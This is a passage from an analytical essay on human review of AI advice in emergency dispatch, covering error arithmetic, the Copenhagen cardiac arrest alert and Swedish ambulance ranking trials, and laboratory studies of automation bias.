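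The developers also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed the tests. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors got through. Neither paper studied emergency staff. The problem could well be worse in emergency work, because a developer can often run the program again, whereas a dispatcher has only one chance to respond to a cardiac arrest.

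### Who gains from the rule and who takes the blame

Green (2021) is more concerned with how oversight rules let institutions avoid responsibility. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, a rule that requires them to do so gives false comfort. The agency can adopt faulty software because a human is checking it, and the vendor can say that the human made the decision. The rule then legitimises the software it was meant to restrain. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce empirical evidence for any human oversight they propose. The public would then review these justifications democratically, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval.

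However, reviewers sometimes override many of an algorithm's errors, as child-welfare staff did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a case Green discusses. Their work is somewhat like call triage because they decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, but they don't have to decide in seconds. Review therefore doesn't always fail, though one county isn't enough evidence that it usually works. Removing the reviewer also wouldn't stop an agency from buying bad software.

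The practical disagreement is therefore about who must produce the evidence. The EU AI Act doesn't require agencies to measure how their reviewers perform, so it does little to address Green's argument.

Elish is concerned about fairness to the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Headlines blamed the accident on human error.

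In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The press soon focused on the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

A dispatcher who has "the final say" is exposed to blame in the same way, and fear of it could affect decisions. If managers question dispatchers only for disagreeing with the software, the safest course for a dispatcher is to agree with it.

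Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiries had traced it to the software before the press took up the story. This suggests that good records and time to investigate can protect operators, which is an argument for keeping an audit trail, not for removing the reviewer. A reviewer can prevent many errors and still be unfairly blamed for the rest. Whether review prevents more errors than it causes is a separate question, which simple arithmetic can partly answer.

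### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. Review removes c × e errors per recommendation and adds f × (1 − e), because the reviewer can spoil only the recommendations that were correct. It therefore reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of these, which removes 20 errors, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 28.5. Review therefore raises the total number of errors from 50 to 58.5.

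There are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the wrongful override rate for review to reduce the total number of errors. The requirement gets stricter as the software improves.

| Software's error rate | Correct outputs for each wrong one | Wrongful override rate that cancels a 40% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
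| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The reviewer in the example helps if the software is wrong more than about 7% of the time and does harm if it is wrong less often. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure could therefore make a useful reviewer harmful. In practice both rates would probably change too, since people tend to override a system less as they come to trust it.

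The calculation assumes that every recommendation is clearly right or wrong, and that the reviewer sees all of them, including decisions not to raise an alert. It also assumes that correcting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and that overriding a correct one always produces a wrong decision. The last assumption is slightly unfair to reviewers, because sending an ambulance a little sooner than necessary may do no harm. The two rates are averages, which can hide useful differences. For example, a dispatcher who overrides the software because a neighbour has just phoned with new information is probably right far more often than one acting on a hunch.

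Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers alert with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the output to see whether reviewers notice them. Bainbridge warned against something similar, because operators who see more failures will stop trusting the system. If seeded errors raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the reviewer would remove ten more errors per 1,000 recommendations, but if distrust also raised the wrongful override rate by just over one percentage point, it would cancel the gain.

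### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

The calculation so far counts an unnecessary ambulance and an untreated cardiac arrest as one error each. To separate them, suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are real emergencies, and the software misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms. The total is still 50 errors.

A cautious reviewer finds five of the missed emergencies and cancels 15 false alarms, but raises 28 new ones. A reviewer who sees only the alerts cancels 20 false alarms, but also three alerts for real emergencies. In the last column, a missed emergency counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

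| | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Cautious reviewer | 5 | 53 | 58 | 103 |
| Reviewer who sees only alerts | 13 | 20 | 33 | 150 |

Compared with the software alone, the cautious reviewer makes more errors but does less harm, while the reviewer who sees only alerts cuts the number of errors by a third but does more harm. This should worry any agency that judges its reviewers by how many false alarms they remove.

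The weight of ten is arbitrary. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on whether AI saves time, handles a similar problem by reporting the break-even value, so that readers can apply their own values. Here, the cautious reviewer is worth having if a missed emergency is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer who sees only alerts does harm if a missed emergency is more than 6.7 times as bad. Few people would rate a missed cardiac arrest below either threshold.

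Evacuations are harder to weigh because moving hospital patients for a flood that never comes can kill people. The weight given to a false alarm can also change during a single night, because when every ambulance is out, the next false alarm may delay the response to a real emergency.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

If software misses 10% of floods and a forecaster working alone misses 20%, the two together would miss 2% (10% × 20%) only if their misses were unrelated.

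Suppose instead that in five of every 100 floods the river gauge has failed and shows a normal level. The software and the forecaster both rely on it, so both miss all five. The software misses another five floods for its own reasons and the forecaster another 15, and these overlap in slightly less than one flood on average. Both therefore miss nearly six floods in 100, about three times the number expected if their errors were independent.

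This also lowers the catch rate. The forecaster finds 80% of floods when working alone but only about 42% of those the software missed. An agency therefore can't use someone's performance without the software to estimate how well they will review its output.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, involved a shared source of this kind. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. As Elish recounts, the investigators concluded that the blocked tubes started the chain of events and the crew's responses led to the crash. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. The autopilot's disconnection at least showed that something was wrong, but a flood model with a stuck gauge might keep producing forecasts that look normal.

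At Three Mile Island, the operators relied on a misleading water reading when they overrode the automatic system, which had the correct one, and their override made things worse. A separate source of information improves review only if it is reliable and the reviewer has some reason to believe it over the software.

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first can also adopt its mistake. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation. This may reduce the software's influence, but it doesn't help reviewers detect the broken gauge, and adding a second reviewer at the same screen wouldn't help much either. To detect it, the agency needs a camera, a second gauge or a phone call to someone by the river.

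### What checking costs

Lijo models checking as a search with diminishing returns. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but takes up ten hours of someone's time if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if the software is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time, which is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), with all times in minutes.

Above that threshold, better software makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the worker rationally checks less as the software improves and errors keep getting through at the same 0.85% rate. If a worker believes the software is ten times as reliable as it is, and its true error rate is above about 8.5%, the worker appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the errors that come back later are counted.

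To be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking, the worker would need to check 352 outputs and find no errors. Emergencies make this much harder because a missed error can do more harm. If one did harm equivalent to 1,000 hours instead of ten, the same formula would require about 36,000 checks with no errors. A large ambulance service could check that many calls, but no flood service will ever have that many floods to check.

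Lijo is an independent researcher, and the essay's only experiment used AI reviewers. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo says the result is not direct evidence about people. The essay's model also leaves out wrongful overrides, so it makes checking look better than the inequality above does.

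A more serious gap for dispatch is that the model counts only working time, not the time callers spend waiting. If a review takes 30 seconds and prevents 20 errors in 1,000 calls, 50 callers wait an extra half-minute for each error prevented. The review may be worth the delay if most of them have minor injuries, but may do far more harm than good if several are in cardiac arrest. A service can avoid some of the delay by reviewing the call while the ambulance is on its way, but this doesn't work for callers to whom the software would send no ambulance.

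Checking also takes attention. Bainbridge describes a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

### Deciding before the crisis

Given the weaknesses of late review, Santoro concludes that agencies should focus on design. If dispatch software sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, having dispatchers override individual recommendations doesn't fix the causes, which are the training data, the measures that stand in for risk, and the choice of what to optimise. Overriding the software in one district can also take resources from another. Santoro wants agencies to make these trade-offs openly before deployment, with democratic accountability, and to test the system under realistic conditions.

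The arithmetic partly supports this. Reducing the software's error rate from 5% to 3% prevents 20 errors in 1,000, as many as the reviewer in the example caught, with no wrongful overrides and no waiting. Elected officials should also decide in advance how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, so that the decision doesn't depend on which dispatcher is on duty.

The objection is that crises often differ from anything the designers planned for. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures can't cover every possibility, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in the system. Mitchell and colleagues say much the same about testing AI agents, whose flexibility makes it impossible to list every failure beforehand. Santoro's example of the white van shows the same weakness, since software can learn the cues that officers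 already use, but the next threat may not involve a van. Priorities can also change during the crisis. For example, a ranking based on travel time to hospital stops making sense if a flood cuts off the hospital.

This objection shows that limits set in advance will be incomplete, but late approval doesn't necessarily make up for what they miss. The reviewer faces the same unfamiliar situation, with little time and perhaps little practice. In a new kind of crisis, someone needs the authority to stop using the software and do something different, which is a bigger job than approving its recommendations one at a time. Santoro leaves some room for this, since managers would still monitor results for unintended consequences.

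Pre-agreed limits can help that person decide when to step in. An agency could switch to manual procedures if a gauge stops reporting, rainfall exceeds anything in the training data, or calls reach twice the usual peak. Staff can check these conditions without relying on the model's own confidence, which may be high when it should be low. The limits won't catch every new situation, and staff can only take over if they still know the manual procedures.

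How much to settle in advance also depends on the time available. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the system. With several minutes to spare, a person can work out what is happening. Earthquake alerts belong with the automatic responses, while hurricane forecasts leave plenty of time for review. Ambulance dispatch falls in between. For such cases, Bainbridge advised gaining time with responses that staff have practised until they are almost automatic.

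## Randomised trials in ambulance dispatch

Two research teams have tested AI advice on live ambulance calls by randomising whether the dispatcher saw it. Randomisation should make the cases with and without the advice alike on average, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance probably comes from the advice. One trial, in Copenhagen, tested an alert for cardiac arrest, and the other, in Sweden, tested a ranking of patients waiting for the same ambulance. Neither team set out to show whether the advice helped more patients survive.

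### The Copenhagen alert

A person in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else has to call, and the caller may mistake the patient's gasps for normal breathing. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) until the ambulance arrives. Each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%, according to Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. They assessed the Copenhagen system with two of the researchers who ran the trial, and report that the city's dispatchers had been failing to recognise about a quarter of arrests during the call.

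A start-up built the software and trained it on recordings of emergency calls from 2014. One part transcribed the call, and another estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest from the transcript. It updated the estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. If the caller said the patient was unconscious, the estimate went up. If the caller then mentioned blue lips, the estimate could pass the threshold and trigger an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

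The developers made the software ignore background noise because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like gasping and set off false alerts. This also made it miss some real clues to cardiac arrest. The developers favoured sensitivity over specificity because they considered a missed arrest much worse than a false alarm.

About 65 dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, worked at the centre. The lead researcher introduced the alert in four one-hour staff sessions, and a month-long pilot gave most dispatchers a chance to see one. Zicari and colleagues say that dispatchers who saw an alert were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, but the trial paper says that those who accepted the alert were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. The difference matters a little because asking again uses up some of the time that an early alert saves.

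### What happened when the alert appeared

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The software also logged the time of hidden alerts, which allowed a fair comparison. Dispatchers couldn't tell a call with a hidden alert from a call with no alert.

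Copenhagen received 226,130 emergency calls in those 16 months, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged a suspected arrest in 5,847 of them, and 5,242 entered the trial. The researchers then removed 4,588, which left 654 confirmed arrests. The removed calls included 4,283 for which the national cardiac arrest registry confirmed no arrest. The other 305 included repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had already started CPR.

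| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | 0.82 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. Recognition speed hardly changed either. Dispatchers recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

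The alert may still have helped, since the recognition figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of about 6.8. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point gain, based on an earlier study of recorded calls. But dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

The 90.5% is surprisingly high, given that dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests across all the calls the software processed. This is probably because the trial included only arrests the software had flagged, which tend to be easier for dispatchers to recognise too. Zicari and colleagues report that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer. This is another case of shared blind spots, and it meant the alert could add less than its overall sensitivity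 suggested.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Recognition with the alert is 93.1% in the text but 93.7% in the table. The recognition times also differ slightly, and one sentence swaps the numbers of recognised arrests between the two groups. A standard chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.23, not the published 0.15. If data were missing for two calls, 296 out of 316 would give 93.7% and a p-value nearer 0.15, but that is a guess. The difference isn't statistically significant with any of these figures. Zicari and colleagues reproduced the findings from an anonymised dataset that the trial's investigators supplied.

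### Why most alerts were false

Across all the calls it processed, the software found more arrests than the dispatchers did but raised many more false alarms. The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the sensitivity and specificity.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |
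| Arrests found, out of 1,110 | about 944 | about 860 |
| False alarms, out of 167,939 other calls | about 4,370 | about 670 |

Most alerts were false because only one call in 152 was a cardiac arrest. For every arrest, the software wrongly flagged about four of the other 151 calls (2.6%). It found 85% of the arrests, so 944 of its roughly 5,310 alerts (17.8%) were correct.

Detecting more arrests would barely have increased the share of alerts that were correct. If the software had detected all 1,110 arrests with the same specificity, only about 20% of its alerts would have been correct. For half to be correct at its actual sensitivity, it would have needed a specificity of about 99.4%, which means eliminating nearly four in five false alerts.

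Dispatchers received 2,581 alerts during the trial. Spread evenly, that would be about 40 each over 16 months, of which 33 would be false and seven real. A dispatcher would therefore have very few real cases from which to learn when to believe an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers would have recognised 22 more arrests, and the others about 20 seconds sooner. If dispatchers had also seen and obeyed the hidden alerts, they would have recognised 54 more arrests in total. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts, which limited the increase.

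Whether that is a good trade depends on how many ambulances are free. Survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital is generally below 10%, so recognising 54 more arrests would save far fewer than 54 lives. The full response also includes a vehicle with a doctor, which is probably scarcer than an ambulance. Still, sending 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised could be reasonable in a city that sends out more than 50,000.

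The calculation also assumes that the software is running. It was down for a quarter of the calls, so if arrests were spread evenly, it would have flagged about 64% of all arrests reported to Copenhagen in that period, compared with the dispatchers' own 77.5%.

### What the trial left out

The main result covers only calls in which the software correctly flagged a cardiac arrest. With the alert on the screen, dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 of 318 arrests (6.9%), which is the closest the trial comes to a wrongful override rate. The researchers removed false alerts before comparing the groups, so the trial can't provide a catch rate for them, and a dispatcher who obeyed every alert would have scored 100%.

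Excluding the false alerts made sense for Blomberg and colleagues, who were studying whether dispatchers recognised real cardiac arrests. But an agency deciding whether to buy the software also needs to know whether false alerts mislead its staff. The trial could have helped answer this, because it also randomised whether dispatchers saw each false alert. If they sent a doctor more often when a false alert was visible than when it was hidden, the alert was misleading them. The paper reports responses to false alerts only for both groups combined.

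The trial also didn't include the roughly 166 arrests that the software missed, so it can't show whether dispatchers who had grown used to the alert became less watchful when none appeared.

Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results came out.

### The Swedish ranking trial

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied how dispatchers decide which waiting patient gets the next free ambulance. Their trial, MADLAD, ran from February 2021 to December 2024. The dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland sometimes have more patients waiting than free ambulances. They usually hold one ambulance back for life-threatening calls, so the queue is mainly patients who a nurse has judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

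The model used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the answers and notes the nurse had recorded, the patient's age and sex, and the type, place and time of the call. It predicted four things: whether the ambulance crew's first assessment would be abnormal, whether they would drive to hospital with lights and sirens, whether they would give treatment, and whether the patient would be admitted within 72 hours or die within 30 days. It then combined these predictions into one risk score, in which the first had the most weight.

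The dispatcher ticked the patients competing for the ambulance and pressed a button, and the server randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was fairly high and in orange if it wasn't. In the other, the server stored the scores without showing them. In both groups, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing which patient would get the ambulance. Dispatchers were supposed to exclude any situation in which another factor would decide the choice, such as distance or a patient lying outside in the cold.

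The researchers judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the highest score, or if the scores were equal. The researchers hadn't trained the model to predict this score, which made the comparison with human judgement fairer.

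In the 1,245 situations analysed, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the ranking and 62.5% without it. The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher with the ranking (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047), though the interval's lower limit of 1.00 corresponds to no effect. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers were less than seven percentage points better than chance without the ranking and nearly 13 points better with it.

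This result warrants caution. The researchers had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Even 1,500 looks too few, because by the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement they expected, from 65.3% to 70.3%, requires nearly 1,400 situations in each group. They also had to estimate some missing vital signs statistically, and acknowledge that changing the random seed for those estimates can change whether the result is statistically significant.

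Dispatchers may also have circumvented the randomisation. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons, mostly because the dispatcher had compared some of the same patients again before any ambulance left. Of these, 200 had first been assigned to the group without the ranking. Dispatchers may have been trying again to see the ranking. The server gave repeated comparisons the same assignment, but adding another patient could produce a new one. The patients in the two final groups were similar, so Spangler and colleagues think bias is unlikely. If they are right about the motive, the repeats also suggest that dispatchers wanted the advice.

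### How dispatchers used the ranking

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the model's ranking and 54.0% of the time when it was hidden, so the display changed roughly one decision in four. Accuracy rose by only six points because the model was often wrong.

If the dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (1.21–2.00) compared with the group without the ranking. By this measure, their overrides lowered their accuracy overall. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and some overrides may have been right for reasons that vital signs don't capture, such as severe pain.

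These figures also imply a catch rate of at most 27%. In 100 situations, the model would have picked the wrong patient about 28 times. The dispatchers overrode it 19 times and made about four fewer correct choices than the model would have made alone. If eight of the overrides had corrected an error, about 12 would have had to introduce one, for a total of about 20, which is more than the dispatchers made. Their wrongful override rate was between 5% and 16%.

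The colour showing the model's confidence made almost no difference to what dispatchers did. They followed 81.7% of the high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones, even though the model would have been right 78.5% of the time in the first group and 67.4% in the second. They clearly weren't using the colour to decide when to check a recommendation more closely. Following the low-confidence recommendations was still reasonable, since 67.4% is better than dispatchers managed without the ranking.

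A common proposal is to let software handle high-confidence cases and leave the rest to people. Spangler and colleagues tried this on their data, using the model's choice when its confidence was high and the dispatcher's when it was low. The combined choices were 71.8% correct, almost the same as following the model every time. This was a flawed test of the proposal, because the dispatchers had already seen the model's recommendation in the low-confidence cases and mostly followed it.

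The ranking may have saved time. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the ranking and 202 seconds without it. This comparison was also unplanned, and the difference could mean either that the ranking helped dispatchers settle difficult choices quickly or that they discussed those choices less.

The dispatchers also didn't seem to learn from the software, since accuracy in the group without the ranking didn't improve over nearly four years. Blomberg and colleagues had worried that dispatchers in Copenhagen might learn from the alerts and do better even when alerts were hidden, which would make the alert look less useful than it was. The Swedish data don't support that worry, though the task was different.

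### Do the two trials disagree?

The trials don't establish that either tool, the ranking in Sweden or the alert in Copenhagen, helped more than the other. On the same scale as the Swedish result, the Copenhagen result is an odds ratio of about 1.42, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 2.49. The estimated effect is larger than in Sweden but much less certain, and the two trials' outcomes are too different for a strict comparison.

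The dispatchers seemed to treat the two tools differently. Those in Sweden changed many of their decisions and may have tried to get advice they weren't meant to see. In Copenhagen, the alert had no visible effect on how fast dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest.

| | Copenhagen alert | Swedish ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| How often the advice was right | 17.8% | 72.2% |
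| When it appeared | During a call, unasked | At the dispatcher's request, with an ambulance free |
| Cost of following it | Often an extra ambulance and doctor | No extra ambulance |
| Who saw it | The person talking to the caller | A dispatcher who also consulted the nurses |

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) write in *To explain or not to explain?* that the Copenhagen dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. The trial doesn't really show this. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they had an alert, and nobody can tell which they would have recognised without one. Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers didn't trust the software because it raised so many false alarms and gave no explanation or confidence level. Two of the trial's authors co-wrote the paper, so the suggestion comes partly from people who knew the control room, but nobody measured trust.

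The Swedish trial counts somewhat against the idea that the missing feature was a confidence level, since dispatchers there had one and didn't adjust to it. They could also click for more information about the risk assessment, but the trial didn't test whether this helped. Amann and colleagues themselves cite evidence that explanations can make a system's errors harder to spot. A dispatcher on a live call would also have only seconds to read an explanation.

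False alarms are a more convincing explanation. If more than four in five alerts are false, it is sensible to rely mainly on what the caller is saying. Copenhagen dispatchers also had more reason to be wary of alerts than dispatchers in Sweden. Following a false alert in Copenhagen could send a doctor to someone who didn't need one, while in Sweden the ambulance was going to one of the patients regardless. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have trained the dispatchers more, which might have helped but wouldn't have made the alerts more accurate.

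The simplest explanation is that there was little room for improvement in Copenhagen. Dispatchers were about to recognise most of the flagged arrests anyway, so they could treat an alert as confirmation without changing the result. These explanations could all be true, and the two trials differ in too many ways to tell which are. A trial that randomly varied the alert threshold could at least show whether dispatchers act on more of the correct alerts when there are fewer false ones.

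### Other research on dispatch

In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched six databases for studies published since January 2021, most recently on 8 August 2026, and found only these two randomised trials. They included 18 studies and assessed most of them for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct that could distort the result. They had some concerns about the Copenhagen trial and rated the Swedish trial as high risk.

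Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None tested its model on data from a place or source not used to build it (external validation). None checked calibration, which is whether events that the model gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Lee and colleagues rated all 11 as high risk. A model that does well on data from one source may not work elsewhere, because callers in another region may describe symptoms differently and another dispatch centre may ask different questions.

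Even where they were developed, the models weren't always better than people. One in Taiwan identified severe road injuries with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. A model in Singapore that sorted calls into three levels of urgency was more accurate than call-centre staff, at 60.8% against 47.6%. But it rated 8.1% of calls as less urgent than they were, compared with 6.7% for the staff, and this is more dangerous than rating calls as too urgent.

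Two further studies looked back at cardiac arrest software already in use. In one, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In the other, the software often missed arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly or said that the patient was breathing normally, or when there was a language barrier. The first two problems could easily mislead a dispatcher too. The remaining three studies used simulated calls or written scenarios.

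The review by Lee and colleagues left out conference papers and preprints, searched only in English, and had one person assess the risk of bias. Its 18 studies don't include *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study published two months before the final search. The model in that study used call recordings and patients' medical histories to detect stroke, with a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. It recognised nine of 14 strokes that operators had missed, a promising result from a very small sample.

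The model also had no external validation. Strokes made up 23% of the calls in the dataset, and at that rate about 54% of the model's stroke alerts would be correct. If strokes were one call in 100, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 4% of the alerts would be correct.

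## Laboratory experiments on catching wrong advice

Researchers can't feed dispatchers false advice during real emergencies, so most of what is known about catching wrong advice comes from experiments with invented or old cases. Participants make decisions with an aid that is usually right and sometimes deliberately wrong. The researchers then compare these decisions with those of people working alone, or with the same participants' decisions without the aid. The aid is often a script rather than an AI, so the researchers can control when it fails.

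The comparison with unaided people matters because someone who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore looks only at cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, and measures how often the person then switched. Where an experiment recorded no first decision, the paper estimates it from a control group that received no advice.

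This line of research began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used automated aids in simulated flight tasks and established the distinction between omission and commission errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes Mosier's explanation that people go wrong because they stop looking. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) summarises research in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information that contradicted it. Making dispatchers open the map before accepting a recommendation might therefore help only some of them.

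### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. It was right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

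| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Overall, on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, using 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower, and the very experienced group scored about the same. That group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, but still corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

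These figures probably overstate the effect of the advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done without one, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to classify. Radiologists can also reasonably disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, which may be why even the best group disagreed with nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for all of a fall of 37 to 60 percentage points.

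In another mammography study, on omission errors, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which fits Mosier's account. Call-takers might likewise listen less closely to calls that software fails to flag.

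Experience seems to protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors rated brain scans with and without false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the false findings and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both cases. But the study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially given the mammography results.

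### Medical students prescribing drugs

Lyell and colleagues included the control that the mammography experiment lacked. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients, using software that could warn them about errors. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In three scenarios the software gave no warnings, and the students knew this. In another three it warned about the dangerous medicine, and in the remaining three it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

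| | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the aid was wrong, students caught about 22% of the missing warnings and 36% of the false ones, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. They could open the reference from the prescribing screen or from the alert itself.

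The wrong aid made both mistakes in the same scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. A student who had just dealt with a false warning may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Real software can make both mistakes together, but it can also miss something without raising any alarm.

The same table also gives a good reason to use the software, even if people are poor at catching its mistakes. Half of the students missed the dangerous prescription when they worked alone, and a correct warning prevented most of these errors. If the two kinds of error are added together and students respond the same way however often the aid fails, the aid would reduce total errors as long as it was wrong in fewer than about a third of scenarios.

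That assumption is doubtful because people who rarely see an aid fail may check it less. The calculation also gives equal weight to leaving out a needed medicine and prescribing a dangerous one, although which error is worse would depend on the patient.

### Judging before or after the AI

One obvious remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated court cases. Participants read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group saw a fictitious AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement, while the other group gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment.

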